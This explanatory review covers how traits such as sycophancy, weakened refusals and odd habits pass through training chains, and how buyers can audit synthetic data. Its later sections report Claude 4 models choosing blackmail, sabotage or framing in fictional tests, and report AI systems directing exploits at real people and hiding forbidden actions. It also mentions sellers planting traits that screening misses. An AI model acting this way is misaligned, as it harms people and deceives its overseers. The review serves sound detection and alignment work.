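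Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, have a similar limit. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed them in 2025 to monitor and control those traits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight of them to compare two kinds of documents that teach a model false facts. The vectors had detected their traits perfectly in earlier checks, but the results of this comparison were less clear. One kind of document scored higher on sycophancy, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but only the difference in sycophancy held for each fact separately. *Knowingly Wrong* notes that a detector with eight fixed traits can't flag a problem that nobody anticipated.

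### Auditing the trained student

After training, a developer can compare the student with the model it started from, even without the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into related words, and also added them to the student's activations to exaggerate whatever training had changed. With the differences added, a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher produced "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

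An agent built on GPT-5 received this evidence and could also ask both models five questions. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. Only one of the 33 models was a case of subliminal learning, and for that model the first agent named cats without asking any questions.

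The signal depends on narrow training. For models trained on false facts, adding one-tenth as much unrelated text substantially weakened it, and when the amounts were equal, the agents generally failed. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so the method would probably find little in a student like Olmo 3, whose training data covers many tasks. Hadley and Gultepe found that students in subliminal learning imitate their teachers at the level of individual activations rather than broader meaning, so an average difference may not always translate into readable words. All 33 models were trained for a narrow purpose, so the success rates don't measure false positives.

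Madl argues that the right audit depends on which part of the student carries the trait. For the masked company names, that part was the output layer. To detect traits carried there, Madl's tool distill-lint looks for tokens that the student favors unusually strongly compared with its base model. It can then remove the preference by editing the output layer. A user who has some clean students for comparison can set the tool's false-positive rate, corrected for the number of tokens it checks.

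Sycophancy was much harder to detect. When Madl masked the words that mark agreement or correction, students still acquired about 63 percent of the teacher's effect. The trait depended mainly on the inner layers, and four audits in two model families failed to detect it. Another of Madl's checks compares the student's first training step with the direction in which the teacher's weights moved, so it requires access to those weights. It predicted transfer almost perfectly in a small digit classifier, but only weakly at best in language models.

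### What a buyer of data can use

The methods differ most in what a developer must have before starting:

| Method | Data | Model weights | Students to train | Needs a named trait? | Evidence on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIFLE | Several datasets from one teacher | Base model | One per dataset | No | None reported |
| SALVE | One dataset | Base model | None | No | Near zero for two traits on random data |
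| Average activations (Wang and colleagues) | One dataset | Base model | None | Yes | Small changes counted as zero |
| Persona vectors | One dataset | Base model | None | Yes | None reported |
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Any web text | Base model and student | One | No | None reported |
| distill-lint | None from the teacher | Base model and student | One, plus clean ones for calibration | No, but finds only single-token preferences | User sets the rate |

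None of the methods in the table requires access to the suspected teacher, so a company can use them on data it bought without knowing which model wrote it. But they all require the weights of the model the company plans to train, so a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an online service usually can't use them on that model. Running SALVE on an open model instead could reveal traits like those in the selected preference data, which affect many models, but could miss a trait that passes only between copies of the closed model.

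For a buyer with the weights, SALVE is the best place to start because it needs only the purchased data and no guess about the trait. The buyer can then use average activations and persona vectors to check for a long list of known concerns. If the data still looks acceptable, the next step is to train a trial student on it, before mixing in any other data, and compare the student's activations with the base model's. Even a modest amount of unrelated text can hide the signal that Minder and colleagues detect.

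A buyer can use STIFLE only if the seller provides several datasets on different tasks and can show that the same teacher generated them. Mixing teachers would undermine the method's main assumption, that the trait is the most consistent thing in the data. A buyer should also ask which teacher the seller used, because the buyer can then test that teacher directly for traits it might pass on. Someone who plants a trait may choose one that public screening methods miss, so a clean result is less reassuring when the buyer has no reason to trust the seller.

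## Training successive models on earlier models' outputs

A student model that passes every screening test may go on to generate training data for the next model. Olmo 3 Think may already be the third model in such a chain, after DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Whether a trait grows, stays the same or fades along the chain depends on how much of it each student retains and how much each round of training adds.

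### A simple calculation

Let x_n be the level of a trait in generation n. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction k of its teacher's level and gains an amount b from other sources, such as the base model, a reward or the fine-tuning itself:

x_{n+1} = k x_n + b

Suppose each model's trait level equals k times the previous model's level, plus b. If k is at least 0 but below 1, the level approaches b/(1 − k), whatever the starting level. The trait can still grow in this case if it starts below that limit. With k = 0.8 and b = 5 percentage points, for example, the limit is 25 percent, so a trait that starts at 10 percent rises to 13 percent, then 15.4 percent, and so on. If k is 1 or more and b is positive, the level rises with each model until it reaches its maximum.

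The transfer ratio that Konig and colleagues measured for weakened refusals can supply k. Their most heavily steered Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 percent of harmful requests, and its student kept 0.61 of the damage. The normal teacher scored 4 percent and the control student 6 percent, so the rule becomes

x_{n+1} = 6 + 0.61(x_n − 4) = 0.61x_n + 3.56

From 92 percent, this predicts 60, 40, 28 and 21 percent over the next four generations, and eventually about 9 percent.

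The same study suggests that the real decline would be faster, because k was smaller for weaker teachers. A Qwen teacher at 59 percent produced a student at 25 percent, below the 40 percent that a constant k predicts. Llama students stayed mostly safe unless their teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, so most of Llama's damage would be gone by the second student. This is a projection, since the study covered one generation and used steered teachers. A student trained to refuse less might pass on its reduced refusal differently than a steered teacher does.

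### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo and colleagues trained a chain of models, each starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the first teacher, and no later model, on 90 questions and answers about loving owls. They then had it write 30,000 lists of numbers and deleted every answer that contained words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining lists, then wrote the lists for the next copy.

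The researchers ran three such chains to the tenth generation. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, their students in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The first drop may be large because the first teachers were trained on text about owls and their students on numbers. From the first generation of students to the fifth, k averaged 0.86, and from the fifth to the tenth it averaged 0.93. If k had stayed at 0.86, the tenth generation would have mentioned owls in about 14 percent of answers.

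Because b is close to zero here, the formula predicts that the preference will eventually disappear if k stays below 1. But k was still rising at the tenth generation, so the experiment can't show whether the preference disappears or levels off. The researchers also calculated how far each student's activations had moved in the direction of the other chains' teachers, and this measure changed more smoothly. By the tenth generation the shift was still 57.5 percent of the teacher's, and it was falling by only about 7 percent with each doubling of the number of generations.

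A student could also have the preference without showing it. When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, though their activations were still shifted toward the teachers'. Adding the students' activation shift to the original model, again without the default prompt, made it mention owls in 19 percent of answers. Nobody has tested whether a student that never shows the trait under any prompt can still pass it on.

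These chains were not typical, because the researchers picked two of the three teachers for the unusually large share of their lists that survived the filter. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left little data, and the preference didn't reach even the first student. The 21.1 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of what an average teacher would produce.

### Repeated training on visible traits

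When the training text openly displays a trait, each student can imitate it. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson et al., 2026) followed seven such traits in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone the researchers called "bliss". In most experiments each model answered requests for personal advice, and the next model trained on those answers. The researchers also tried free-form documents and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

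| Training in each round | Model that each round starts from | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the previous model's answers | Initial model | The trait held or faded |
| Training on the previous model's documents | Initial model | The trait held or faded, but grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | Previous model | The trait often grew, sometimes to an extreme |
| DPO | Initial model | The trait held or faded, with one exception |

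The rare cases of growth under SFT were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. In ten repeats of the 24-example case with new random seeds, it never grew. Larger datasets made traits more stable but not stronger, and bliss lasted at least 20 rounds.

The trait's growth under SFT also damaged the models. The most superstitious one ended up writing little except lucky emojis, which a developer would easily notice. The output of models trained with DPO mostly stayed readable as the trait grew, though the sentences became very short.

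DPO differs because, in each round, the researchers treated the previous model's answers as better than the initial model's. This pushed the model further from its starting point every round, and the changes added up because the weights carried over. Restarting each round from the initial model removed nearly all of the growth. A company that keeps updating one model on users' ratings may create similar pressure if users consistently prefer flattery.

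The study may have missed slow changes because it counted a trait as growing only if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 by a late round, and it used only 12 questions per trait. It also used far less data than a commercial developer would.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI investigated its models' frequent mentions of goblins, a habit that persisted across several commercial releases. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit came from the reward for the "Nerdy" personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

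OpenAI describes a loop in which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the rewarded text made the habit stronger. After the company retired the personality in mid-March 2026, mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

The creatures in GPT-5.5's SFT data are good evidence that generated text passed the habit on to later models. But OpenAI didn't report training a model without that text, so we can't tell from its account how much of the increase the text caused. In the calculation above, the reward added b again in each round, so the habit could have grown even if each model kept only part of what it inherited.

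Cleaning the data required some judgment, because filtering by a list of banned creatures could easily have removed legitimate examples. The company found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Biases that return in every generation

A trait can also grow without any reward if the base model or the way it generates text keeps adding to it. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested how well language models could identify people's professions from their biographies, and how much their accuracy differed by gender. The gender gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points in models trained repeatedly on human text, but reached 14 to 20 points with synthetic text, depending on the method. The gap generally widened before there was a significant drop in scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, so a developer who tracked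 only capability would have noticed the problem late.

Political lean has moved in different directions in different experiments. Roe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained on its own articles. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), chains of small models wrote increasingly neutral tweets while staying on political topics. Most of those chains switched at random among four base models. When the researchers used the same base model throughout, chains built on Falcon3-1B seemed to lean slightly further left than those built on Llama-3.2-1B.

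The formula predicts that last difference. After many generations, k^n is close to zero and little of the first teacher's influence remains, so the chain's level depends mostly on what the base model adds each time. Roe and colleagues also cite a theoretical result, tested on a preference for length, that repeated training amplifies biases a model already had.

### Model collapse and the loss of variety

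Research on chains of models initially focused on quality. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output deteriorate and lose rare content first, an effect called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) attributes it to errors from limited samples, models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training, which build up over generations.

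Limited samples alone can remove many rare phrases from the training data. If a model uses a certain phrase in one of every 1,000 answers, there is a 37 percent chance that a set of 1,000 answers won't include it. A model that learns only from a set without the phrase has no example of it to copy, and its own output will probably contain even fewer rare phrases.

In an idealized loop with no human text, the model eventually produces only one outcome. The chance that a given outcome is the one that remains equals its original share. A habit that appears in 10 percent of answers would therefore end up in every answer in about one chain out of ten and disappear from the others. The average across all chains would still be 10 percent.

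This can distinguish a loss of variety from an inherited trait, though a single chain may not be enough. In repeated runs, inheritance moves students toward their teacher's trait, whereas chance losses vary from run to run. A developer who sees a habit spreading can rerun the chain with new random seeds. The developer can also check for the signs of collapse that Xie and Hu list, such as fewer distinct phrases and early losses of accuracy on rare subjects. They add that collapse always makes a model worse, while an inherited trait can be harmless or even useful.

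Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that Shumailov's result depends on throwing the original data away. If developers keep it and add each generation's output to it, the models don't collapse. Later theory partly supports them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replaces real data drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. After T generations, the expected distance between the original distribution and the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

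1 − exp(−T² d / (128πn))

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n the smallest sample used. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the minimum is about 0.02 after 10 generations and 0.92 after 100. Keeping even 1 percent real data changes this outcome qualitatively.

Other researchers are less optimistic about mixing. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which errors level off when data accumulates, but also work in which collapse persists in mixed data or is only delayed. These findings may conflict partly because researchers define collapse differently, since a model can stop getting worse and still be worse than one trained on human text alone. Keeping original data seems to help a great deal, but so far nobody has found a proportion that is safe for every model and task.

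Changing the training loss can also delay model collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) introduces a loss that ignores tokens the model already predicts with high confidence, which are more likely to be machine-written. With this loss, models could train on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

None of these remedies targets traits. Mixing in human text might dilute a teacher's trait, but Vo and colleagues list that as an open question. A model can also pass on a bias without losing any of its variety.

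### Passing on wanted traits

Developers can use the same process to give a model better values. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic did this after Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. In many of the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 was both the teacher and the student. The scores below average three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

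| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned choices, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with answers that avoid the bad act | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, answered under an added instruction about ethics | About 30 million | 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | About 1 |

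Training on answers that only showed good behavior had little effect. Answers that also explained the reasons for the behavior worked much better. Training on advice to users worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The advice also did better than the dilemmas on a broader audit of Claude's behavior.

Claude drafted each answer in the advice data under an instruction to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. It then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The student still made misaligned choices in 19 percent of cases when it was trained on answers that had not been rewritten. A model can teach a copy of itself to behave better than the original does because the instructions and the rewriting make the training text better than the teacher's usual answers.

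The team also trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though neither was about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. But the models still answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, which suggests they hadn't fully adopted the character they had learned about.

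OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker effects from training on documents. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in similar situations, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AIs. These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the two companies used different models, documents and later training. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which may have helped preserve what the model learned from the documents.

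Anthropic's view has also become more cautious. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had already warned that good results on their tests couldn't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. A developer can therefore count on passing some good behavior to a student, but can't assume that it will apply in unfamiliar situations or carry over to models trained on the student's outputs.

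### Records that make a trait traceable

To trace a trait back through a chain, a team can start with the latest model that shows it, then test that model's teachers and the model it was trained from. If one of them already has the trait, the team repeats the process from there. If none does, the trait probably arose in that round of training, and its prompts, filters and rewards need a closer look. All of this requires records from the time of training:

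| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Weights or exact version of every teacher and starting model | Test them again, have them answer new prompts and compare their activations with the student's |
| Each prompt and answer, with the models that wrote and rewrote it | Replace one teacher's answers while keeping the prompts |
| System prompts and temporary instructions | Test each model under the conditions in which the trait is likeliest to appear |
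| Filter rules and rejected examples | Check whether selection favored a trait and how much data each teacher supplied |
| Rewards and the starting checkpoint of each round | Find habits that began in reinforcement learning or built up over repeated rounds |
| Random seeds and training settings | Rerun a step to find out whether the trait arose by chance |

The finished dataset can't replace these records. Anthropic removed its added instructions from the examples before training on them, so a later reader would see careful answers but not the instructions that prompted them. Vo and colleagues needed the original teachers' weights to measure how far the tenth generation still leaned toward those teachers. Their teachers also shared one recipe, but the filter left some of them with almost no data, so no one could tell from the recipe alone how much data each student trained on.

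OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had its own usage data and reward scores, but text collected from the web usually lacks this information. *SynthSentry* (2026) similarly says that the known remedies for model collapse rely on developers controlling the training loop, knowing which model generated the data or having labels for it.
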